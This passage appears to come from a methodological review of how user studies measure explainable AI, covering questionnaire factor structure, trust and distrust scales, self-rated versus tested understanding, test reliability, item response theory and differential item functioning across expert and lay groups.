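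Chen and Eickhoff (2024), in *Evaluating Search System Explainability with Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing*, started from the view that explainability has many dimensions. They found 26 aspects of it in the literature, such as trustworthiness and faithfulness, and wrote one positive and one negative item for each. Each crowdworker rated one of three search interfaces. The first used bars to show how much each search word had influenced the ranking, the second showed relevance and confidence scores, and the third gave no explanation. After excluding careless responses, Chen and Eickhoff used 200 of the remaining 459 for the exploratory analysis and the other 259 for the confirmatory one.

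For the 26 aspects, parallel analysis suggested one factor, while another common rule suggested two. Chen and Eickhoff tested both solutions and preferred the two-factor one, naming the factors "utility" and "roadblocks". All seven utility items are worded positively, and all twelve roadblock items negatively.

Some of this split may be due to content. The utility items are mostly about whether the search engine is useful and its results convincing, while most of the roadblock items are about not understanding why the results are in a particular order. But trustworthiness is the only aspect for which both versions were kept, and the item about trusting the order of the results ended up on the utility factor, while the item about not trusting it ended up on the roadblock factor.

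Wording alone can produce such a split. Someone who tends to agree with statements will partly agree both that they trust the ranking and that they don't. This weakens the correlation between positive and negative items but strengthens the correlations within each set, so a factor analysis can sort them into two groups. Chen and Eickhoff removed people who often contradicted themselves, which should reduce the problem, but they allowed some inconsistency because the questionnaire was long.

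### Trust and distrust

The same problem affects the Trust between People and Automation scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000), the most common questionnaire for measuring trust in AI. Seven of its items are about trust and five are about distrust, such as "The AI is deceptive". Its developers concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one dimension, so many researchers reverse-score the distrust items and calculate a single score.

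Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested whether trust and distrust form one factor or two, using ratings from 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other, for example by claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. A single factor fitted the ratings badly, and separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better. Three of the researchers had already found the same split in a smaller study of an AI system for valuing real estate. Both sets of items were highly reliable, with alphas of 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust.

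The table compares the one-factor and two-factor models in the three studies that report both.

| Questionnaire | One factor: CFI | One factor: RMSEA | Two factors: CFI | Two factors: RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features (Rossberg and colleagues) | 0.865 | 0.320 | 0.989 | 0.092 |
| Categorical features (Rossberg and colleagues) | 0.935 | 0.211 | 0.991 | 0.079 |
| Search explainability (Chen and Eickhoff) | 0.937 | 0.089 | 0.968 | 0.068 |
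| Trust in AI, all 12 items (Scharowski and colleagues) | 0.887 | 0.157 | 0.952 | 0.103 |

A two-factor model still fits the trust questionnaire poorly. Scharowski and colleagues recommend dropping "I am wary of the AI", which loaded on both factors, and "I am familiar with the AI", which had little in common with the other items. Even without these two, the fit was inadequate for three of the four videos.

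All the distrust items are negatively worded, so wording could also explain this split. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that psychologists have independent theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. They also have some evidence from a separate questionnaire about emotions. Trust correlated more strongly with positive emotions (0.40) than distrust did (−0.14), while distrust correlated more strongly with negative emotions (0.46) than trust did (−0.32). If trust and distrust were exact opposites, their correlations with each kind of emotion would be equal in size. But the emotion questionnaire also has separate positive and negative items, so a general readiness to endorse negative descriptions might account for some of the difference.

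Without the two weak items, trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.67. This figure again combines good and bad examples, which shift the two scores in opposite directions, so it makes trust and distrust look more like opposites than they were. The means and standard deviations for each video imply a correlation of only about −0.4 among people who watched the same video.

Scharowski and colleagues found that one factor fitted the eight-item AI trust scale compiled by Hoffman and colleagues well, including in nearly all the separate analyses of each video. But only one item is negatively worded, and a single item can't form its own factor, so the scale may have one factor because it barely measures distrust.

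### Six constructs that were nearly two

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test with ratings of explanations. An AI system classified product reviews as genuine or fake and justified its decisions either with a list of reasons written by a language model or by highlighting words in the review. The 166 participants marked which type was better on items for six constructs: understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load.

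The items within each construct were consistent with one another, with alphas between 0.71 and 0.88. But most of the constructs failed the test of discriminant validity, which checks whether measures of supposedly different constructs are distinct. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99 after correction for measurement error, and all the correlations among the five constructs other than cognitive load were at least 0.87. Naveed and colleagues' standard was that a construct should share more variance with its own items than with another construct, but satisfaction shared 75% with its own items and 98% with understandability.

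Only cognitive load correlated weakly with the other constructs, at between 0.21 and 0.35. This may mean that people can at least distinguish effort from quality. But cognitive load was also the only construct for which the researchers had to reverse the answers, so it may have separated for the same reason as the negative items in the search study.

Naveed and colleagues kept all six constructs because earlier research distinguishes them and each was reliable. They warn that differences between the constructs are provisional, but are less cautious in writing that each dimension "independently favored language-based explanations". The five overlapping constructs correlate so highly that their results are close to one result reported five times. The participants clearly preferred the written reasons, but the study can't show that they also understood them better.

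### Common quality or general liking

Such a dominant factor may appear because good qualities go together in explanations. A list that includes the features that mattered is more complete, more useful and a better basis for trust than one that doesn't, and people may notice this. Alternatively, people may form an overall impression and rate every item to match it, which psychologists call a halo effect. Naveed and colleagues suspect that this happened in their study. For the bank, a halo effect would mean that the lay users' 4.1 might have more to do with the friendly layout, or with whether they got the loan, than with the list's content.

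The evidence leans towards ratings reflecting general liking, but not decisively. In the XEQ data, much of the common factor comes from people who saw the same thing, and the item about improved understanding is least related to it. In the fake-review study, people hardly distinguished satisfaction from understanding. But participants in Rossberg and colleagues' study did separate understanding from approval, so people don't always rate everything alike. Many explanation questionnaires may just contain items too similar for anyone to tell apart.

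An experiment could distinguish the two interpretations by changing one property at a time. The bank could remove the most important feature from its list in one version and improve only the layout in another. If people judge each quality separately, removing the feature should lower ratings of completeness more than ratings of clarity, and the new layout should hardly affect completeness. If they rate how much they like the list, the better layout should raise ratings of completeness too.

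The bank could also show everyone the same list for an imaginary applicant and randomly assign each person to imagine being pleased or disappointed with the decision. Those who imagine disappointment might reasonably find the list less useful, because they want to know what to change. But they have no such reason to find it less accurate, so lower accuracy ratings from them would point to general liking.

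Measures outside the questionnaire also help show whether two ratings are distinct, because ratings that both reflect only liking should relate to other measures in the same way. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed six items on how predictable a system seems. In a study with 200 people, factor analysis didn't settle whether the items measure one factor or three related ones. In a second study, also with 200 people, those who found the system more predictable were better at predicting its outputs, while those who trusted it more were worse. Both results are hard to explain by liking alone. Nobody can run this check on XEQ's four dimensions with the published data, because Wijekoon and colleagues didn't give their participants any other questionnaire or test.

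## Whether people who say they understand an AI system can predict it

Ratings of explanations correlate strongly with one another, but that doesn't show whether they measure understanding. A test can check this independently. If self-ratings and tests measure the same thing, people who rate their understanding higher should also score higher on the test, and an explanation that raises one score should raise the other. The bank could ask its lay users to predict the system's decisions on 20 new applications, then see whether those who rated their understanding 5 do better than those who rated it 3.

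Even if the construct is the same, the correlation won't be 1, because both scores contain random error. The correlation to expect is

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the test)

If both scores have a reliability of 0.5, a perfect relation between the things they measure will show up as a correlation of 0.5. A low correlation can therefore mean that the ratings measure something else, or that one of the scores is mostly noise.

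### An experiment with explanations of known accuracy

Baer and colleagues designed a task in which people could rely only on the explanation. Participants saw a jagged, randomly generated line with a peak or valley added somewhere along it. A simulated AI labelled the line Class A if the addition was a peak and Class B if it was a valley. The line had many other peaks and valleys of similar size, so a heatmap highlighted the stretch the AI had used. Participants had to work out the rule themselves. They predicted the label for 20 lines, with feedback after each, then another 20 without feedback.

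The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to heatmaps that overlapped with the right stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Average accuracy on the last 20 lines was 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the difference between 85% and 100% overlap could be due to chance.

With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 labels, while many others scored close to chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right.

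Participants also rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Averaged over the four conditions, these ratings correlated at 0.65 to 0.83 with each other, but at no more than 0.24 with accuracy. This looks like good evidence that the ratings measure something other than the ability to predict the AI.

The correlations between ratings and accuracy differed by condition. With fully correct heatmaps, they ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other conditions they were mostly near zero, although the correlation for helpfulness reached 0.25 at 85% and 0.22 at 55%. Among the people who saw fully correct heatmaps, the correlations were 0.21 to 0.33 for the 23 good predictors and −0.15 to 0.10 for the other 28. Baer and colleagues cautiously suggest that ratings may be least informative where they would matter most. That would be a problem for the bank, which doesn't know how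 accurate its lists of features are.

### How much of the gap is noise

Luck is a simpler explanation for some of these low correlations. If everyone guesses on 20 two-way questions, their scores will still differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The standard deviation in the 55% condition was 12.5 points, so most of the differences between these people's scores were probably due to luck, which ratings of understanding can't predict.

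The Kuder–Richardson formula 21 (KR-21) estimates the reliability of such a test from its mean and standard deviation alone:

KR-21 = k / (k − 1) × (1 − M(k − M) / (k s²))

Here k is the number of questions, M is the average number of correct answers and s is their standard deviation. With fully correct heatmaps, people averaged 13.8 correct answers out of 20 with a standard deviation of 4.74, which gives a reliability of 0.85. The table lists the results of the formula for all four conditions. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.35 when the heatmaps are fully correct, roughly the middle of the reported range, and shows how much the lower reliabilities would reduce it.

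| Overlap of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | KR-21 reliability | Reported correlations with ratings | Expected from reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 0.85 | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.35 (assumed) |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 0.67 | mostly near zero, highest 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 0.29 | mostly near zero | 0.20 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 0.21 | mostly near zero, highest 0.22 | 0.17 |

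The near-zero correlations at 70% and 55% are about what noise would produce, since in groups of 50 a correlation has a margin of error of nearly 0.3. Those at 85% are harder to attribute to noise, because the test still separated people fairly well there.

Even the 85% result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last column assumes that ratings and real skill correlate equally strongly in every condition. People differed less in skill when the heatmaps were less correct, so there was less variation for the ratings to reflect. If a given gain in skill raises ratings by the same amount in every condition, the expected correlations fall to about 0.21, 0.07 and 0.05. An observed correlation near zero is then unsurprising even at 85%. It is also unsurprising among the 28 weaker predictors who saw fully correct heatmaps, since many of them were close to guessing.

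KR-21 assumes that all the questions are equally hard, and it underestimates reliability when they aren't. Some lines probably were harder than others, because the random peaks and valleys could partly mask the one that counted, so the true reliabilities may be somewhat higher. Item response models avoid this assumption by estimating the difficulty of each question, but they need every person's answers.

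The condition with fully correct heatmaps is therefore the most informative about how ratings relate to tests. Single ratings have a reliability of perhaps 0.75, judging by how strongly they correlate with one another. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.35 for error in both scores gives about 0.44. This is far from 1, so self-rated and tested understanding overlap but don't look like the same construct. With only 51 people, though, the uncorrected correlation could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.6.

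### Where averages disagree

The effects of chance on individual scores largely cancel out in a group's average, so an unreliable test can't explain a disagreement between averages. In Baer and colleagues' study, 59% of people with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI works. At 55% overlap, where accuracy was barely distinguishable from guessing, 37% still agreed.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem with explanations of reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and had to say which goal each agent was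 pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from the agent's training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heatmap of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

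Participants rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although their test scores with the sentence were little better than guessing. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although their scores with it were second best. A developer relying on these ratings would have had little reason to choose the video over the sentence.

Towers and colleagues also found that people's ratings of an explanation mostly didn't correlate with their own accuracy, and concluded that self-reports can't show whether an explanation works. This part of their evidence is weaker because each person answered only four questions per explanation. For the video, the published counts of correct answers imply a KR-21 reliability of about 0.35. The researchers suggest asking ten or twelve questions next time, which would raise the reliability to about 0.6.

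With the video, people had some sense of when they were right. They were correct 31% of the time when they felt unconfident and 60% of the time when they felt very confident. With the sentence, the figures were 29% and 21%. People may be able to judge their own understanding only when an explanation gives them something to understand. This would fit the higher correlations Baer and colleagues found with fully correct heatmaps.

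The rating questions discussed so far may have been too vague, because someone who agrees that they "understand how the AI works" hasn't claimed that they can predict it. Schuff and colleagues asked directly about prediction, with items such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give". In their second study, people saw how a simple system classified 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. The system made systematic mistakes, such as treating "Wasn't good..." as positive. People then predicted its output for new sentences and rated how predictable it was.

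The correlation between self-reported understanding and the ability to predict the system was 0.05, so the scale alone was almost no help in identifying who could predict it. The positive relation the researchers report appeared only in a model that allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for trust and several other variables.

People rated the system as more predictable when a heatmap showed the importance of each word than when a bar chart showed the same information, but they didn't predict it any better. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people's predictions got much worse, but their ratings didn't fall. This helps explain the low correlation, because the quarter of participants who had a noisy system predicted it less well without rating it lower.

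Schuff and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the noise because they could judge for themselves whether a review was positive, and mistook this for knowing what the system would do. In their first study, which used invented rules about shapes, people had no such knowledge, and their ratings did distinguish more predictable systems from less predictable ones. If this is right, the bank should be wary of its lay users' score of 4.1. Most people have views on who should get a loan, and may think they understand the system because a list matches those views.

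Some recent ratings did track performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, people who rated an explanation's explanatory power more highly made fewer errors in the test (a correlation of −0.32 with error), as did those who were more satisfied with the practice phase (−0.39). Satisfaction with the AI agent itself was almost unrelated to error (−0.07). The −0.32 correlation pools people who saw placebo explanations with people who saw informative ones, but the two groups' ratings differed by only about 0.3 standard deviations, too little to account for most of the correlation. Asking people to rate the explanation or the practice may therefore reveal more about their performance than asking them to rate the AI agent.

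### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand complex things. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of various devices and natural phenomena and then to explain how they work. After trying, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion is weaker for facts, such as the capital of a country, and procedures, such as how to bake something, where people can more easily tell whether they know the answer. Rozenblit and Keil proposed that the illusion arises partly because people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. An AI explanation that lists influential features seems well suited to producing this mistake.

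In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in a setting very close to the bank's. Participants saw 16 loan requests, an AI system's estimate of each borrower's risk of default, and shading that showed how much each feature had raised or lowered the estimate. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after exploring the system, after writing an explanation of how it works, after taking an eight-question test, and after seeing their results. Forty people did this with a moderator present and 107 did it alone online.

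| When people rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After seeing the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

People rated their own understanding higher after seeing the explanations, then lower again after being tested. The online group's final rating was below the one they gave before seeing any explanation. People had learned a little, since they correctly answered an average of 2.85 of the eight questions with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

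The fall in ratings doesn't prove that the earlier ones were wrong. Chromik and colleagues had told participants that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, while only a 7 meant understanding the effect of individual values and how they interact. For most of the test, people had to say which fifth of the scale the estimated risk would fall in. Someone could correctly rate themselves a 4, do badly on the test, and then choose a 3 because the test had changed their idea of what understanding requires. But the test can't explain why the moderated group lowered their ratings after writing an account, before they had seen any test questions. The online group, who spent about seven minutes writing compared with the moderated group's eleven, hardly changed their ratings at that point.

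We also can't learn much about individuals from this test. The scores varied less than they would if all the questions were equally hard and everyone were equally likely to answer them correctly, so KR-21 is negative. The questions must have differed in difficulty, but even allowing for that, there is little sign that the test could rank people by understanding. The evidence for an illusion comes from the change in average ratings.

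Explanations may create a false sense of understanding, and more detailed ones may remove it. *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which showing people the inside of a model improved their tested understanding but could overwhelm non-experts and lower their self-rated understanding. A later experiment with similar explanations had the opposite result, which researchers attribute to the change of topic from student admissions to finance. Schuff and colleagues cite a parallel from university teaching, in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less.

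*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether lay people understand rules for making decisions fair. Under the simplest rule, demographic parity, if 40% of job applicants are women, 40% of the offers should go to women. In a first survey, 147 people answered nine questions about this rule. People who were more confident that they could apply it scored higher, with a correlation of 0.39. The test had an alpha of 0.71.

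The result did not hold up in a second survey of 349 people, which covered four fairness rules. The test's alpha fell to 0.38. Saha and colleagues removed the questions that worked badly for each rule, but found no relationship between confidence and the remaining score. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because if the underlying relation had been as strong as before, even the original test should have given a correlation of nearly 0.3, which would be easy to detect with 349 people. Mixing the rules may have contributed, since one of them was markedly harder than demographic parity. If people didn't feel less confident about the harder rule, pooling would weaken the correlation, much as the noisy systems did in Schuff and colleagues' study.

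In both surveys, people who understood the rule better tended to like it less. In the first, people who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 correct answers, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed with it. The relation was much weaker in the second survey, but the results are still a reason not to treat approval as a sign of understanding.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations tended to raise self-rated understanding, but their effects on tested understanding were mixed. The review lists 22 papers that measured self-rated understanding and 25 that tested understanding, but only nine that did both, so most of the literature couldn't show whether the two measures agreed.

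### Knowing that and knowing how

The comparison so far has judged ratings against test scores, but prediction is only one thing people can do with their understanding. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, knowing that something is the case, from "enabledness", knowing how to do something. Each can be shallow or deep. One of the paper's examples is a short computer program that prints the song "99 Bottles". A learner with shallow enabledness can make it start at 77 instead. Someone with deep comprehension sees why the loop eventually stops and notices that the program will wrongly print "1 bottles" near the end.

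At the bank, an applicant who reads that debt counted most against them has shallow comprehension. If they can also work out whether paying off €4,000 would be enough, they know how to use the explanation. An engineer might understand in detail how the model combines debt and income but be unable to guess its decision on a borderline case. Buschmeier and colleagues think comprehension and knowing how to use an explanation usually depend on each other, since complex actions tend to require some comprehension, but they needn't develop at the same rate.

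Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern that the AI used. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of the nine may have learned to link a shape under the highlight to a label without understanding the rule. With 85% overlap, 17 people named the right pattern, but only eight of them predicted at least 16 labels correctly. The others may have known to look for a peak or a valley, but the slightly misplaced heatmap pointed them to the wrong one.

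Some of the difference between the two tests is also measurement error. A curve is hard to describe in a sentence, and an answer that briefly mentioned "peaks" could count as correct. The two researchers who coded the answers initially disagreed on 27 of the 200. But if two tests of understanding can give such different results, a modest correlation between a rating and one of them doesn't make the rating worthless.

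People may be better at judging whether they have understood an explanation than whether they have understood the system. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found a picture of a model's decision boundaries easy to understand and a description of its architecture hard. They also scored higher when tested on the picture than on the description, but the test covered information stated in the explanations. A lay user at the bank who correctly believes they have understood the list might still be wrong to infer that they know what the system will do next.

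The kind of understanding that matters depends on the user's task. An applicant who wants to reapply needs to know what to change, so the bank should test whether people can pick the change that would reverse a refusal. An auditor who reports on the system must be able to describe its rules correctly, and even someone who predicts the system well may not be able to do that. High ratings can't replace any of these tests, but ratings remain useful for finding out what people will want to read or who is likely to challenge a decision.

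### Whether the relation is the same in different groups

There are reasons to expect engineers and lay users to overestimate their understanding by different amounts, which would distort a comparison of their average ratings. Chromik and colleagues studied educated lay people, and warn that the illusion of understanding may be stronger or weaker in other audiences, such as physicians or risk managers. If both groups overestimated their understanding equally, the difference between their average ratings would still be meaningful.

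In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had a language model write explanations of the charts that explainable AI methods produce. Among 128 participants, the added text raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, most of all for people with the least previous exposure to such methods. These beginners may have had the most to learn, or they may have been the most easily persuaded by fluent text that they understood the charts. Truss and colleagues didn't test actual understanding, so their data are consistent with both explanations.

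Researchers could compare the correlation between ratings and test scores in each group, but differences in the test's reliability can make this comparison misleading too. Suppose the bank's engineers differ widely in how well they predict the system, while most of its lay users are guessing. If the test's reliability is 0.85 among the engineers and 0.29 among the lay users, the same underlying relation could appear as a correlation of 0.35 for the engineers and 0.20 for the lay users. The bank might conclude that engineers judge their own understanding more accurately, when the test had only failed to distinguish the lay users from one another.

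Baer and colleagues asked participants whether they had a technical background. The counts for each condition add up to 66 people who did and 134 who didn't, although the total row of their table swaps these two numbers. They don't report whether the two groups differed in accuracy, in ratings or in how ratings related to accuracy, but their data are public, so anyone could start by making that comparison.

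Comparing people with and without a technical background would reveal only large differences. The condition with fully correct heatmaps, where the test worked best, has 16 people with a technical background and 35 without. The margin of error would be about 14 percentage points for a difference in average accuracy and around 0.6 for a difference between two correlations.

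## Whether test questions about an AI system are equally hard for different groups

Response styles affect test scores less than ratings, but people can often answer test questions correctly without understanding the AI system, and some groups can do this more easily than others. A larger sample would therefore make a comparison between people with and without a technical background more precise, but not necessarily fair.

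Suppose a hospital uses a model that decides whether a chest scan shows pneumonia. The hospital gives radiologists and lay users explanations of several of the model's diagnoses, then asks them to predict the model's output for new scans. If the model and a radiologist each diagnose 90% of scans correctly and make their mistakes independently, they are both right on 81% of scans and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. A radiologist who ignored the explanations and diagnosed the scans would score 82%, while a lay user who guessed would score 50%, although neither understands the model.

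Engineers have a different advantage, which is practice at reading charts. Suppose people see a bar chart of the features behind a diagnosis and have to say which feature counted most against pneumonia. An engineer who has seen many such charts knows which direction means "against", but a lay user may not. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the hospital also uses the chart as the explanation. If it does, a lay user who can't read the chart has learned less about the model and should get a lower score. If the chart appears only in the test, the lay user may understand the model and still get the question wrong.

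### Answers that come from knowing the subject

Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, had 112 Americans predict whether various people earned more than $100,000 a year, based on eight facts about each person, such as age, education and occupation. Participants then saw a model's prediction. One of four groups also saw charts of how much weight the model had given each feature. At the end, everyone answered nine multiple-choice questions about the model.

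People who had seen the charts were better at naming influential features, choosing a change that would reverse a prediction, and predicting the model's output. They were no better at detecting the model's errors, which makes sense because that mainly takes knowledge of who earns a lot. A recruiter might do well on error-detection questions without having learned anything about the model.

In another question, people had to pick the feature that mattered most for one person. Of those who had seen the charts, 64% got it right, but nobody in the other three groups did. Those three groups had roughly 84 people in total if all four were about the same size. Even if all eight features had been options, guessing would have produced about ten correct answers, so common sense probably led these people to the wrong feature. Knowledge of the subject can therefore make a question harder as well as easier.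 If the hospital's model relied on a label at the edge of the scan, radiologists might be the least likely to suspect it.

The hospital could reduce the radiologists' advantage by choosing test scans so that the model is wrong on half of them. A radiologist who diagnoses 90% of scans correctly and expects the model to agree would then predict its answer correctly on 90% of the scans it gets right and 10% of those it gets wrong. That averages 50%, the same as guessing. But the test would contain far more of the model's mistakes than users normally see, so the scores wouldn't show how well people predict the model in everyday use. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by using random lines, which nobody has prior knowledge about, but a hospital can't do that with scans.

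Choosing test cases carefully doesn't always remove the need for background knowledge. To pick the best classifier, participants in *Conversational Explanations* had to know which part of a picture should matter. The same design would favour radiologists if the pictures were chest scans.

Papantonis and Belle addressed familiarity with the charts by teaching participants to read them, then keeping only those who correctly answered at least two of three questions about them. These steps were sensible, but they applied only to the group that saw the charts. Some of that group's advantage may come from excluding people who would have struggled with any test.

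### Scoring answers with item response theory

Questions also differ in difficulty, whoever answers them. Item response theory is a family of models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. A common version is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, meaning their understanding of the AI system. Like a factor, it usually has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The difficulty b is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination a is how steeply that chance rises around that point. If a question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, a person of average ability has a 27% chance of answering correctly, and someone two standard deviations above average has a 73% chance. With a discrimination of 2, the chances are 12% and 88%, so the question separates the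 two people better.

In this version, the chance of a correct answer falls towards zero for people who know very little, but on a question with two options, anyone can guess correctly half the time. A three-parameter model allows for guessing by setting a lower limit on the chance of a correct answer. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, found that this model fitted answers to their test of general AI knowledge better than the simpler ones. They aimed for at least 500 people to get stable estimates and analysed answers from 514, but few user studies of explanations are that large.

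A one-parameter model needs less data because it assumes that questions differ in difficulty but not in discrimination. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) used one in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* to compare two ways of explaining an AI model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. Participants first made predictions from their own knowledge. They then learned about the AI model, either from a written report or by choosing questions in a chat window, and finally predicted its output for the same cases. The researchers called the first score "intuition" and the last "model understanding", and estimated case difficulty separately for each.

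The two groups had similar intuition scores, so prior knowledge is unlikely to explain why the chat group scored higher on model understanding (p = 0.004). Based on the reported test statistic, a randomly chosen person from the chat group would outscore one from the report group about 65% of the time. Prior knowledge did matter for individuals, since intuition and model understanding correlated at 0.43 in the report group. Mindlin and colleagues needed the first phase to know how much of a person's final score might reflect what they already knew about incomes.

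The item response model probably made little difference to this result, because the researchers' test used only ranks. If everyone answers the same questions, a one-parameter model ranks people in the same order as their number of correct answers does. Difficulty was also estimated separately for the intuition and understanding questions, so the two scores are on different scales. Subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much a person learned, because a score of zero on both may only mean that they did as well as the average participant each time.

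Mindlin and colleagues first used medical data about diabetes. In a preliminary study with 80 computer science students, some looked up the feature names online or resorted to guessing. The researchers then switched to data about incomes, a topic everyone knows something about. This solved the vocabulary problem but made it easier to predict the model from common sense. Doctors would have had an advantage on the diabetes data because they know both the terms and the subject.

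Mindlin and colleagues also analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final predictions by "work-life balance", a random variable that the explanations always listed as least important. They treated this as a sign of inattention, but someone who paid attention but misunderstood the explanations could make the same mistake. In a comparison of experts and lay users, such a rule would make the group with more confused members look better than it is, because it would remove those members.

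### Fact, prediction and free-text questions

Many tests mix several types of question, and some types may be easier for one group than another. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built such a test for a dashboard that shows whether an algorithm suggests job vacancies fairly. The dashboard combines four fairness metrics into an overall score, using weights that users set. Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers took the same test before and after using the dashboard for about 15 minutes.

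| Type | Questions | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 2 | 2 | What does an impact ratio of 0.75 mean? |
| Prediction | 4 | 4.5 | What happens to the overall score if one metric gets much worse? |
| Free text | 3 | 6 | How does the dashboard calculate the overall score? |

The researchers scored written answers with a rubric. For the question on the overall score, people got half a point each for writing that it indicates fairness, that higher is better, that it includes the four metrics, and that the metrics have weights. They lost half a point for incorrect information. Two researchers independently scored 10% of the answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.728 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and one of them scored the rest. Under this rubric, someone who understands the weights perfectly but doesn't bother to mention that higher is better misses half a point.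 People who are used to writing full answers, perhaps because of their job, will score higher with the same understanding.

Verheyden and colleagues included two questions about the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the algorithm suggests vacancies to one group divided by the rate for the most privileged group. In the first test, 40 of the 70 participants picked the right definition from a list, but 16 of those 40 scored zero when asked to explain the ratio in their own words. The researchers conclude that recognising an answer is easier than producing one.

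That is only part of the explanation, because 11 of the 30 people who did not pick the right definition got full marks for their written one, compared with 18 of the 40 who did. Performance on one question was therefore barely related to performance on the other, even though both were meant to test understanding of the ratio. The multiple-choice question required people to interpret the number 0.75, while a written answer only had to say that the ratio is about groups and compares a group with the most privileged one to get full marks.

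HR employees and job seekers didn't differ significantly in their total scores, but this doesn't show that the questions were equally hard for both groups. Verheyden and colleagues chose the impact ratio partly because it was familiar in the company they worked with, so HR employees may have found the questions about it easier. If job seekers found some of the other questions easier, the totals could still be the same. *Differential Item Functioning*, a textbook chapter, describes how such differences can cancel out or add up over a whole test. Detecting them requires comparing the groups on individual questions.

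### Differential item functioning

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. In uniform DIF, the question is harder for the same group at every level of ability, so its difficulty b differs between the groups. In non-uniform DIF, its discrimination a differs, so the gap between the groups changes with ability and may reverse.

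Groups can differ in average scores without DIF. If radiologists really understand the model better, they should do better on most questions. *Time to Renovate the Humor Styles Questionnaire?* gives an example from personality research. Men scored at least slightly higher than women on all four scales, but no item showed notable DIF by gender. The score differences therefore seem to come from the people rather than from individual items.

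To separate the two, researchers compare people from different groups who have similar total scores. The Mantel–Haenszel method does this by dividing people into score bands. In this example with invented numbers, 100 radiologists and 100 lay users answer one question about the pneumonia model.

| Score on the whole test | Radiologists right | Radiologists wrong | Lay users right | Lay users wrong |
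|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| High | 45 | 5 | 40 | 10 |

The common odds ratio is

OR = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

where A and B are the numbers of radiologists who answered right and wrong, C and D are the same for lay users, and N is the number of people in the band. The low scorers contribute 30 × 30 / 100 = 9 to the top and 20 × 20 / 100 = 4 to the bottom. The high scorers contribute 45 × 10 / 100 = 4.5 and 5 × 40 / 100 = 2. The odds ratio is therefore 13.5 / 6 = 2.25, so a radiologist's odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times those of a lay user with a similar total. The ratio is 2.25 within each band too, so the DIF is uniform, even though the gap is 20 percentage points among low scorers and 10 among high scorers.

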